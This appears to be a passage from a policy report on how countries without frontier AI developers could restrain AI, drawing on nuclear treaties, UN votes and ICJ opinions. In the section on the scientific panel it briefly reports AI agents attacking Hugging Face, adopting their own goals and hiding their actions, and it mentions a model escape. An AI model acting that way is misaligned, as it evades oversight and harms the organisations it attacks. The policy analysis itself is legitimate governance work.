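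Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes other ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Chips may spread to so many places that nobody can find them all. Companies may learn to train models across many small sites. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to other governments that it has deleted every copy. Some of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse, and Barnett sees no reliable sign that would warn governments in time. He therefore recommends acting early.

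This supports the proposal's sense of urgency, but it also gives outsiders a reason to be careful with export bans. Barnett wants the chip supply chain to stay concentrated in a few places so that new chips can be tracked. An embargo would encourage both the United States and China to build complete supply chains of their own, so if it failed to stop development, it could make a later agreement harder to verify. He also warns that a deal would be more difficult if more states stood apart from both powers, since Washington and Beijing could no longer bring their allies with them. A coalition could remove some of this difficulty if it kept its own members together, but would make it worse if it broke up.

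Members' leverage may also shrink for economic reasons. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic influence if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of those countries' economies. Trade with Europe, for example, would then matter less to Washington. In that case, the coalition would be strongest at the start, when the fewest governments would be worried enough to join.

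### A way back for members

Leicht's complaint about off-ramps concerns what a government can do if the plan goes badly. After banning American AI services and losing American chips, it could hardly return to its former position without conceding defeat. Finke (2026) offers some ideas for an exit in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but he assumes a treaty that both NATO countries and China have signed.

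Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none defined the conditions under which the whole treaty would end, though most set rules for countries that wanted to leave. For AI, he recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax them. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest any company has built a frontier data centre, so members could leave in time to stay ahead of a rival outside the treaty that had begun to build one.

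MIRI's draft requires a country that leaves to give twelve months' notice and to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one country's departure could restart the race.

A shorter notice period for withdrawal would make it easier for countries to sign a treaty that the United States and China have not joined, but it would also make it easier for the United States to bribe a member to leave. If India could leave in four months, the United States would soon get what it had paid for. If India had to give a year's notice, the United States would have to keep its offer open while the other members pressed India to stay, and an American president might not want to wait that long. But a government can ignore the notice period, and the only penalty would be whatever the remaining members were willing to impose.

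A fixed term has a similar weakness. A government could tell its voters that the sacrifice would end after five years, but the developer states would also know the end date. Finke notes that developers could spend the last years of a limit preparing to expand. A superpower outside the treaty could also plan its stockpiles around the embargo's end date.

The Montreal Protocol also lets a member withdraw after four years with one year's notice, but no member ever has. By the time members could leave, almost every large economy had joined, so a country that left would have faced the ban on trade with non-members. Members of a treaty that covered only a fifth of the world economy would regain far more trade by leaving than they would lose.

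## What the nuclear treaties show

Countries without nuclear weapons have tried to reduce the risk from those weapons through treaties in two ways. They bargained over the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers wanted, and almost every country has since joined it. They also wrote the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which every nuclear-armed state opposed and none has joined.

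### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though other members dispute whether the withdrawal was legal.

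The UN's disarmament office publishes the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. These are the main duties:

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states get them | The five nuclear-weapon states |
| II | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear members |
| III | To let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all peaceful nuclear material | Non-nuclear members |
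| IV | To help one another use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes | All members |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All members |

The duties of the non-nuclear states are much more exact than the disarmament duty. The first non-nuclear members had about two years to bring their inspection agreements into force. Article VI calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date" and gives no date for disarmament. The preamble mentions ending the manufacture of nuclear weapons and destroying the stockpiles, but it states aims and imposes no duties.

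The non-nuclear states cannot fix this by voting to amend the treaty, because an amendment needs the support of all five nuclear-weapon states. But Article X let a majority of members decide, twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and the five could not veto that decision.

### What the superpowers conceded in 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they negotiated it in a committee that included eight neutral and non-aligned countries. Mexico, one of the eight, proposed amendments on disarmament and peaceful technology. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, American officials saw that other countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status" and wanted the nuclear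 powers to accept some obligations too. The disarmament article came out of these talks. Mexico also proposed wording close to Article V, which promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for example in mining. Nobody found a good use for such explosions, and by 1995 Finland was calling the article a dead letter.

The superpowers made these concessions because they needed the signatures of countries that could have built a bomb. President John F. Kennedy had feared that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s (quoted in Firmage 1969). According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, Australian atomic officials thought they could build a bomb "on short notice", and their prime minister objected to giving up the option for 25 years. Argentina and Brazil refused to sign because the treaty would have barred them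 from conducting their own peaceful nuclear explosions, and they joined only in the 1990s.

*Risky Business*, by the American nuclear-risk group NTI, credits the treaty and the system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nobody can know how many there would have been without the treaty, since some countries would have chosen not to build nuclear weapons anyway, because of the cost or because the United States protected them. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so the superpowers got most of what they wanted from the bargain.

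### The extension conference of 1995

By April 1995 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had 178 members, so 90 votes would decide its future. The nuclear powers wanted to extend it indefinitely. Some non-nuclear states preferred to extend it 25 years at a time, because the nuclear powers would then have to ask for each new extension and show what they had done about disarmament.

The approaching deadline may already have helped. In January the United States dropped its demand for a right to leave a future test-ban treaty after ten years. In March negotiators in Geneva agreed to begin work on a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs need. On 6 April, eleven days before the conference opened, Britain and France gave up the exceptions they had wanted in the test ban. The end of the Cold War had made all of these steps easier, so the deadline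 can't fully explain them.

At the conference, the non-nuclear states had less leverage than the voting rule suggests. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a detailed account by a British disarmament group, counted 78 countries, not including China, that backed indefinite extension in their opening speeches. Most of them had no nuclear weapons. They wanted the treaty to last because it restrained their neighbours, so ending it would have hurt them at least as much as Washington. In terms of the earlier test, K was very high and the threat to withhold the extension was not credible.

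South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, made this argument openly. He opposed attaching conditions to the treaty's survival, asking what would happen if the nuclear powers failed to meet them. He proposed extending the treaty indefinitely, with closer reviews and a set of principles for judging every member's progress. Some other developing countries called this a betrayal. American diplomats had been lobbying South Africa almost weekly, but its reasoning also made sense for a country that wanted no new nuclear powers in Africa.

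Opponents of indefinite extension tried to unite too late. In the second week of the conference, ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, met in Bandung, Indonesia. The movement's leaders asked them to support rolling periods of 25 years, but many African members had already promised to back indefinite extension, and the meeting ended without agreement. In New York, 11 countries sponsored the rolling extension, while 104 sponsored Canada's resolution for indefinite extension.

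The nuclear powers could have won a vote, but they weren't sure how one would go under disputed voting rules, and many Western governments thought a divided result would weaken the treaty. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, used this wish for unity to negotiate a package in private with about 25 countries. On 11 May the conference adopted the extension without a vote, along with principles on disarmament and a stronger review process. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* describes "a consensus that a majority existed". The conference also adopted a resolution on the Middle East, which Arab states had demanded because Israel was outside the treaty.

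The non-nuclear states had therefore traded their agreement not to hold a vote, which was worth less than the extension itself. The table compares the main promises with what happened.

| Promise in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Finish a test-ban treaty by 1996 | Countries adopted it in September 1996, but it has still not taken effect |
| Show "utmost restraint" in testing until then | China tested a weapon four days after the extension; France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996 |
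| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material | No treaty; the Geneva negotiating body is deadlocked |
| Make systematic efforts to reduce arsenals | Russia and the United States made large cuts, but their last arms-control treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone; Israel is still outside the treaty |
| Hold more thorough reviews | More meetings take place, but the last three review conferences failed |

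The promise with a deadline, to finish negotiating a nuclear test-ban treaty by 1996, had the best result. Non-nuclear states had insisted on that date against French reluctance, and the negotiators met it. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has openly tested a weapon since, although the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020. But the US Congress had already put 1996 in a law, so the non-nuclear states were pushing the most powerful country towards a date it could accept.

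The reductions in warheads are also hard to credit to the conference. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, according to a count cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Much of that drop resulted from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The non-nuclear states also lost their best source of future leverage. If the treaty had been extended for 25-year periods, they would have had another vote in 2020, just as arms control between the superpowers was breaking down. But that vote would probably have had the same weakness as the one in 1995, since most members would still have wanted to keep the treaty.

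### Review conferences from 2000 to 2026

Members review the treaty every five years and normally adopt a final document only if no member objects. In 2000 the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and agreed to 13 steps towards doing so. One step was to preserve the treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. The 2005 conference failed, and the 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, the last substantive document that members have agreed on.

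In 2015 the United States blocked the final document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference over a proposed conference on the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the next one over references to the nuclear power plant it had occupied in Ukraine. The review conference of April and May 2026 also failed, and three had never failed in a row before, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*.

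The immediate dispute in 2026 was over Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February. According to unnamed diplomats quoted in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the Americans insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

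Outsiders' leverage is easier to see in the successive drafts than in the final disagreement. Although the five nuclear powers were quarrelling with one another, they worked together to remove commitments to take specific steps. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists among the deletions criticism of the growth of arsenals, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty doesn't mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Most of the non-nuclear states saved a passage supporting the test ban when the United States tried to remove it. They also obtained a procedure for questioning the nuclear powers in person about their progress, but it was lost with the rest of the document. The next conference is in 2031.

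Requiring consensus at NPT review conferences gives the nuclear powers a veto that the treaty does not give them. BASIC, a British think tank, argues in *The False Binary Consensus Versus Failure and the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that the treaty's article on reviews allows other outcomes. For example, a majority could publish its own assessment, but the nuclear powers could ignore it because the non-nuclear states have nothing to withhold in response.

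A non-nuclear state can still threaten to leave the treaty. Article X allows withdrawal with three months' notice, and American officials warned at the outset that a country could legally come close to building a bomb and then withdraw. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers after the 2026 conference that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. But a country that left would face suspicion, sanctions and possibly attack, so very few governments could use this threat.

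### The ban treaty of 2017

Some countries, frustrated with the NPT, sought a treaty that the nuclear powers couldn't block. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, food supplies and the climate. The organisers wanted to move the discussion away from military strategy, where the nuclear powers could claim greater expertise, to medical and environmental evidence that any government could assess.

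In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies stayed away from the talks. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, because its parliament had pressed the government to go. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted on 7 July 2017 with 122 countries in favour, the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The same day, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend to ever join.

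The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans making, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also bans hosting another country's weapons and helping anyone do what the treaty prohibits. A nuclear-armed state could join if it agreed to destroy its arsenal under a plan with a deadline. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, after reaching the 50 ratifications it needed. As of April 2026 it had 95 signatories and 74 full members, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

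The test-ban treaty of 1996 shows why the countries that negotiated the 2017 treaty let it take effect without the nuclear powers. The test ban must be ratified by 44 named countries, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, and after thirty years and 178 ratifications it is still not in force. The nuclear powers have mostly obeyed it anyway. The 2017 treaty is in force, but it binds no country that has nuclear weapons, and nearly all its members had already renounced them by joining the NPT.

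### Has the ban changed anything?

Some investors have responded to the treaty. ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund and one of the largest in Europe, decided in January 2018 to sell its shares in companies involved in making nuclear weapons. It cited changes in society, including at the international level, which fits the treaty's timing. But other funds had adopted similar policies years before the treaty, and some European asset managers have relaxed their rules on arms since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The companies' main customers are governments, which will keep paying for missiles and submarines even if a pension fund sells its shares.

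The effect on American allies was brief. Germany and Norway attended the first two meetings of the treaty's members as observers, in 2022 and 2023. No NATO member attended the third, in March 2025. Sweden voted for the treaty but decided in 2019 not to sign it. According to Swedish press reports, the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had warned that signing would harm military cooperation between the two countries.

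Supporters also hope the treaty will slowly make nuclear weapons disreputable, as earlier bans did for chemical weapons and landmines. The strongest evidence for this came in November 2022, when the G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States, Russia and China, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The ban treaty's members had condemned nuclear threats in similar terms five months earlier, but Russia's threats over Ukraine probably influenced the G20 statement more than the treaty did. Two years after the statement, Russia lowered its declared threshold for nuclear use, and in March 2026 France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal. The treaty may yet do more, since a norm can take decades to influence governments, but it has not stopped any nuclear-armed state from doing what it wanted.

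### New Zealand's refusal of nuclear ships

New Zealand went further on its own. In July 1984 it elected a Labour government under David Lange, who had promised to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In early 1985 the United States asked to send the USS *Buchanan*, an old destroyer that ran on ordinary fuel but could carry nuclear depth charges. Lange's government could not be sure that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, so it refused the visit.

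The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut back intelligence sharing. In August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the two countries' alliance with Australia. It did not impose trade sanctions, which would have hurt New Zealand's farming economy much more. New Zealand's parliament made the ban law in 1987. The opposition National Party had wanted to repair the alliance, but it accepted the ban before winning the 1990 election because voters supported the policy. No American warship visited again until November 2016.

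New Zealand could sustain its refusal because R, the harm from retaliation, was low. It had no hostile neighbour, so losing American protection mattered much less than it would for Taiwan or South Korea. K was close to zero, since turning a ship away takes almost no resources. The law also made the policy more credible, as Schelling would have predicted, because a minister could no longer trade it for a favour.

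New Zealand's refusal did not change what the United States did with its weapons. Washington took nuclear weapons off its surface ships only after September 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing. The United States punished New Zealand partly to discourage other allies from copying it, and no other American ally went as far.

But New Zealand's policy kept nuclear weapons out of its harbours whether or not Washington gave way. A country could similarly keep AI models out of government networks unless the developer proves that an independent body has tested them. This would protect its hospitals and ministries from buying a faulty model, but not from an attack by a model in another country, like the agent that entered the Australian portal.

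### Comparing nuclear weapons and AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could give up | The option to build, which perhaps 15 to 25 countries had | The option to build, which very few countries have |
| What the leading powers feared | More countries with the bomb | The other developer state getting ahead |
| Evidence of the danger | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and hundreds of tests | Smaller incidents and disputed forecasts |
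| Who decides to build | Governments | Companies, which their governments can restrain |
| Sales to outsiders | None | Developers want customers everywhere |

Countries without frontier AI developers have commercial influence that countries without nuclear weapons lacked. A country that bars an untested AI model takes revenue from its developer, whereas New Zealand bought no American warheads and so had no purchases to withhold. Companies also depend on investors and customers in a way that the nuclear powers' armed forces do not, so a treaty like the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons might affect OpenAI's shareholders more than that ban affected the Pentagon.

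The more important difference is that outsiders have less to give up in AI than they did with nuclear weapons. The superpowers accepted Article VI, weak as it was, because they badly wanted other countries to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, since every additional nuclear-armed country made a war more likely. If Kenya or Peru promised never to train a frontier model, the United States and China would gain nothing, because Kenya and Peru couldn't train one in the near future anyway. Most outsiders would therefore have nothing to offer in an AI version of the 1968 bargain.

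Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a different exchange, in which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Belfield notes that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in their production depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear good has between six and 59 makers. The exchange would give outsiders a reason to accept inspection, but no leverage over the United States, which designs the chips and would help decide who gets them. Outsiders would receive chips, as NPT members receive peaceful nuclear technology, and would again rely on the leading powers to restrain themselves.

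### Who has something to renounce?

A few countries without frontier developers could plausibly build a frontier model. France, Canada, Britain and South Korea have experienced researchers, the United Arab Emirates has money, and India or the EU as a whole could pay for a large programme. None of them could build one "on short notice", as Australia thought it could with a nuclear bomb, and all would need American-designed chips unless they developed their own.

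Other countries' promises not to build frontier AI have little value while the United States and China are racing, because each worries mainly about the other. Those promises would become valuable if the two agreed to stop, because their pause would be safe only until a company elsewhere caught up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A could catch up in 24 months, B in 30 and C in 36. If A promised not to, the pause could last 30 months, and if B promised too, it could last 36. But a promise from B alone would add nothing, because A would still catch up after 24 months.

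Each of these countries could then ask for something in return, such as a seat on the treaty's council or the right to inspect American and Chinese data centres. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar need for West Germany, Italy and Australia, which could bargain only because the two superpowers had already decided that they wanted a treaty.

Other outsiders could give up a different kind of option. A country with cheap electricity could promise not to host developers trying to escape limits elsewhere, a promise that matters more as chips spread. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could promise not to supply countries outside an agreement. Such promises would be worth most to a superpower that had accepted limits and feared that its rival's companies would move abroad.

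The 1995 NPT extension conference also has a lesson for outsiders negotiating an AI treaty. The nuclear powers wanted the NPT to continue, so the other members could use their votes on extension as leverage. In a treaty that limits frontier training, the developer states would be the ones under restraint, so an approaching expiry date would strengthen their position instead. Finke considers a fixed term that ends with a vote on extension a simple option with good precedent, but outsiders would do better to make the limits permanent and let their own commitments expire, for example by promising for only five years at a time not to build or host frontier models. To have that promise renewed, the developer states would have to show every five years that they had kept their own.

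## Votes in the UN General Assembly

Each of the 193 members of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly, and 191 of them have no frontier AI developer. These countries can easily win a vote there, as countries without nuclear weapons did in 2016 when the Assembly agreed to negotiate a ban on those weapons. Using the result to put pressure on a developer is much harder, because most Assembly decisions are only recommendations.

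### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Assembly discuss almost anything and make recommendations, but governments don't have to follow them. Important questions, such as those about peace and security, need a two-thirds majority, and others need a simple majority. Abstentions don't count as votes, so a resolution can pass with the support of well under half the members.

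The Assembly has authority over the UN's own affairs. It sets the budget, creates new bodies, appoints their members and can call a conference to write a treaty. It can also ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court in The Hague, for an opinion on a legal question. The United States and China cannot veto any of this, though the United States is charged 22% of the regular budget and can disrupt the UN's work by paying late.

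Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that every member state must carry out, including sanctions and military force. But a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. China and the United States are both permanent members, so either can block an order to restrain its own companies. In 1986, after the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply. The Assembly then made the same demand by 94 votes to 3, and the United States ignored it.

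The Security Council could make binding rules on AI if the United States and China, the two developer states, both wanted them. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI might require other countries to stop companies on their territory from catching up, while letting the United States and China decide how strictly to regulate their own. Even that is a long way off. At a Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

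### The votes on AI

In 2024 the two developer states, the United States and China, supported each other's AI resolutions. The United States drafted one on safe and trustworthy AI, and China drafted one on helping developing countries build AI skills. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. In August 2025 it also adopted without a vote a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all governments.

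Since then the United States has regularly voted no:

| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | Drafted it | Supported it |
| July 2024 | AI skills in developing countries | No vote | Supported it | Drafted it |
| August 2025 | Creating the panel and the Dialogue | No vote | Did not block it | Supported it |
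| December 2025 | Military uses of AI | 167–5–5 | Against | For |
| December 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Against | Did not oppose it |
| February 2026 | Appointing the panel's members | 117–2–2 | Against | For |
| November 2026 (committee) | Russian draft on the panel and the Dialogue | 79–57–42 | Presumably against | For |

In February 2026 only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the appointments to the panel. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia. The appointments passed, and the panel began work. Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, said "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence (AP 2026). The United States could have raised this objection six months earlier, when the Assembly created the panel.

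China's voting record looks more cooperative, but these resolutions required little of it. None limited the training of civilian models or required developers to have models tested before release. A vote for a resolution that did either would be stronger evidence that China is willing to accept restraint.

The Russian draft shows how much a majority depends on who writes the text. Russia proposed it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. It supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue but opposed the "monopolization" of AI by a few countries and corporations, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Brazil, India and China voted for it in the Assembly's economic committee on 24 November, according to the Russian site 72news.ru. Western countries, many of which had voted to appoint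 the panel, opposed the draft. It won 58% of the votes cast for or against, so it would have failed if it had needed two thirds. The full Assembly is due to vote on it in December.

### Three years of votes on autonomous weapons

The Assembly has voted more often on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control:

| Date | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
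|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained |
| December 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | For |
| December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| October 2026 (committee) | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained |

The United States supported the first two resolutions partly because they called for little. In 2024 it strongly opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the Assembly settled for informal talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The 2025 resolution did not open negotiations either, which Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign, called extremely disappointing. In October 2026, 163 countries called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

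Three weeks later, at a conference in Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The treaty has 128 members, which take decisions by consensus. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The vote may still have helped. In early October the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's report *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The members settled on two years and left open the possibility of a binding treaty. But this is a small gain from 163 votes, and the conference might have reached the same compromise without them.

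### Taking negotiations away from a veto

A majority of states can use the General Assembly to adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked at a conference requiring consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at such a conference. Days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it.

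Governments that want limits on frontier AI could use the same procedure. They would first have to agree on a text, and fewer would help than would vote for a general resolution. By September 2026, 76 states had backed moving to negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The October resolution, which did not commit states to anything, received more than twice as many votes.

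### Evidence and definitions from the scientific panel

The panel's 40 members serve for three years and come from 37 countries, with two from the United States and two from China. Its preliminary report, which went to all 193 member states on 1 July 2026, found that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. The panel included only findings with broad scientific support. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, said the world "can no longer say we did not know", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

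The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later, with representatives from 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants. Governments can discuss AI there, but the Dialogue has no power to make rules. Rein Tammsaar, one of its chairs, called the risks "very real" but warned governments not to "stop the innovation" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

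The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's first brief, published on 21 September, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so, and this attack met all three conditions. The panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

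Most governments cannot test a frontier model themselves, so the panel gives them an assessment that comes from neither the US government nor a company. This could raise V, the value that an outsider puts on lower risk, and make the outsider more willing to accept the downsides of using a lever. But the panel reviews existing research and has no right to inspect laboratories, so it will learn about unreleased models mainly from what developers choose to disclose.

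The UN climate convention is an encouraging precedent for how quickly evidence can lead to a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990. The Assembly opened negotiations that December, and governments adopted the convention in May 1992, which the United States ratified. At the same speed, the AI panel's 2026 report would lead to a treaty in 2028. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990, because the convention set no binding limits.

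The panel's definitions may be useful sooner. Its brief defines loss of control of an autonomous AI system as the point when people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop it. Australia could put that definition into the law it is drafting on incident reports, and the EU could use it in guidance to companies. A developer could then send the same report to both, and would find it harder to argue that an escape was not a loss of control.

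A treaty can also adopt an Assembly definition decades later. In 1974 the Assembly defined aggression, the illegal use of armed force by one state against another. Members of the International Criminal Court used that definition when they wrote the crime of aggression into the court's statute in 2010. But they barred the court from trying citizens of non-member states, including the United States and China, for this crime.

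### Asking the International Court of Justice

The ICJ can hear a case between two states only if both accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China does so in general. But the Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the consent of the states it concerns. The court then explains what the law requires, though its opinion isn't binding.

In December 1994 the Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The vote was 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, so a request can pass with about as much support as Russia's AI draft received. In July 1996 the Court found, by seven votes to seven with its president's casting vote, that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal. It could not decide whether this was true in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. All the judges agreed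 that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion.

No nuclear-armed state gave up its weapons as a result of the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, later sued Britain, India and Pakistan for failing to negotiate disarmament. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without considering whether the countries had met their obligations. The opinion's main legacy is the preamble of the nuclear ban treaty, which repeats the duty to negotiate.

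In its 1996 opinion, the Court also said that Assembly resolutions can be evidence that states regard a rule as binding. But it found that the resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish a ban, because they had drawn many negative votes and abstentions. The December 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems would have the same weakness, because six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. In earlier cases, the Court had also given special weight to the practice of the states that a rule affects most. For frontier AI, those would include the United States and China.

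The International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025 is more useful to countries without frontier developers. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, led the campaign for the opinion, and the General Assembly requested it without a vote in 2023. The judges found unanimously that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so may have to stop the conduct and pay compensation. The Court found that this duty also binds states outside the climate treaties, although some large emitters had argued that only those treaties applied.

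Even without an AI treaty, the Assembly could ask the Court a similar question about what a state must do to prevent AI companies on its territory from causing serious harm abroad. The Court could start from its 1949 ruling that Albania was responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in Albanian waters. A duty to warn would have been relevant to Australia, which waited 83 days to learn of the Medicare breach. But the 1949 ruling concerned a government that knew of the danger. If a developer keeps an incident secret, its government can claim that it did not know, unless the Court also finds that the government had to require developers to report incidents.

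The judges would find AI harder than climate change. They had decades of research and several treaties on emissions to rely on, whereas the AI panel is less than a year old and its members disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The Court might state only a general duty to be careful, and the United States could reply that its existing laws meet it. A developer state could also argue that its survival depends on staying ahead of its rival, which is close to the exception the Court left open in 1996.

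The International Court of Justice took almost 19 months to give its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons and almost 28 to give the one on climate. If the Assembly requested an opinion on AI at the end of 2026, it would probably receive an answer between the middle of 2028 and the spring of 2029. Lawyers could then use the opinion in national courts, including American ones, where a judge's order can bind a developer. The US government is less likely to respond. In January 2026, six months after the climate opinion, it announced that it would leave the climate convention.

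### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the main campaign for international bans on the most dangerous AI systems and uses. Two research groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign and launched it at the Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to reach an agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

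The organisers proposed that the Assembly pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that a group of willing governments start them with a joint statement. They also hoped that the July Dialogue would produce a list of red lines. They report that diplomats from more than twenty countries have taken part and that the same six dangers, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, came up in all their workshops.

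By early December 2026 governments had not reached an agreement, and neither of the proposed routes had led to negotiations. On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework that took the full year would come eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and it might not contain any bans. The leaders' call of September 2026 includes mandatory testing, common standards and a possible new UN institution, but it is not binding.

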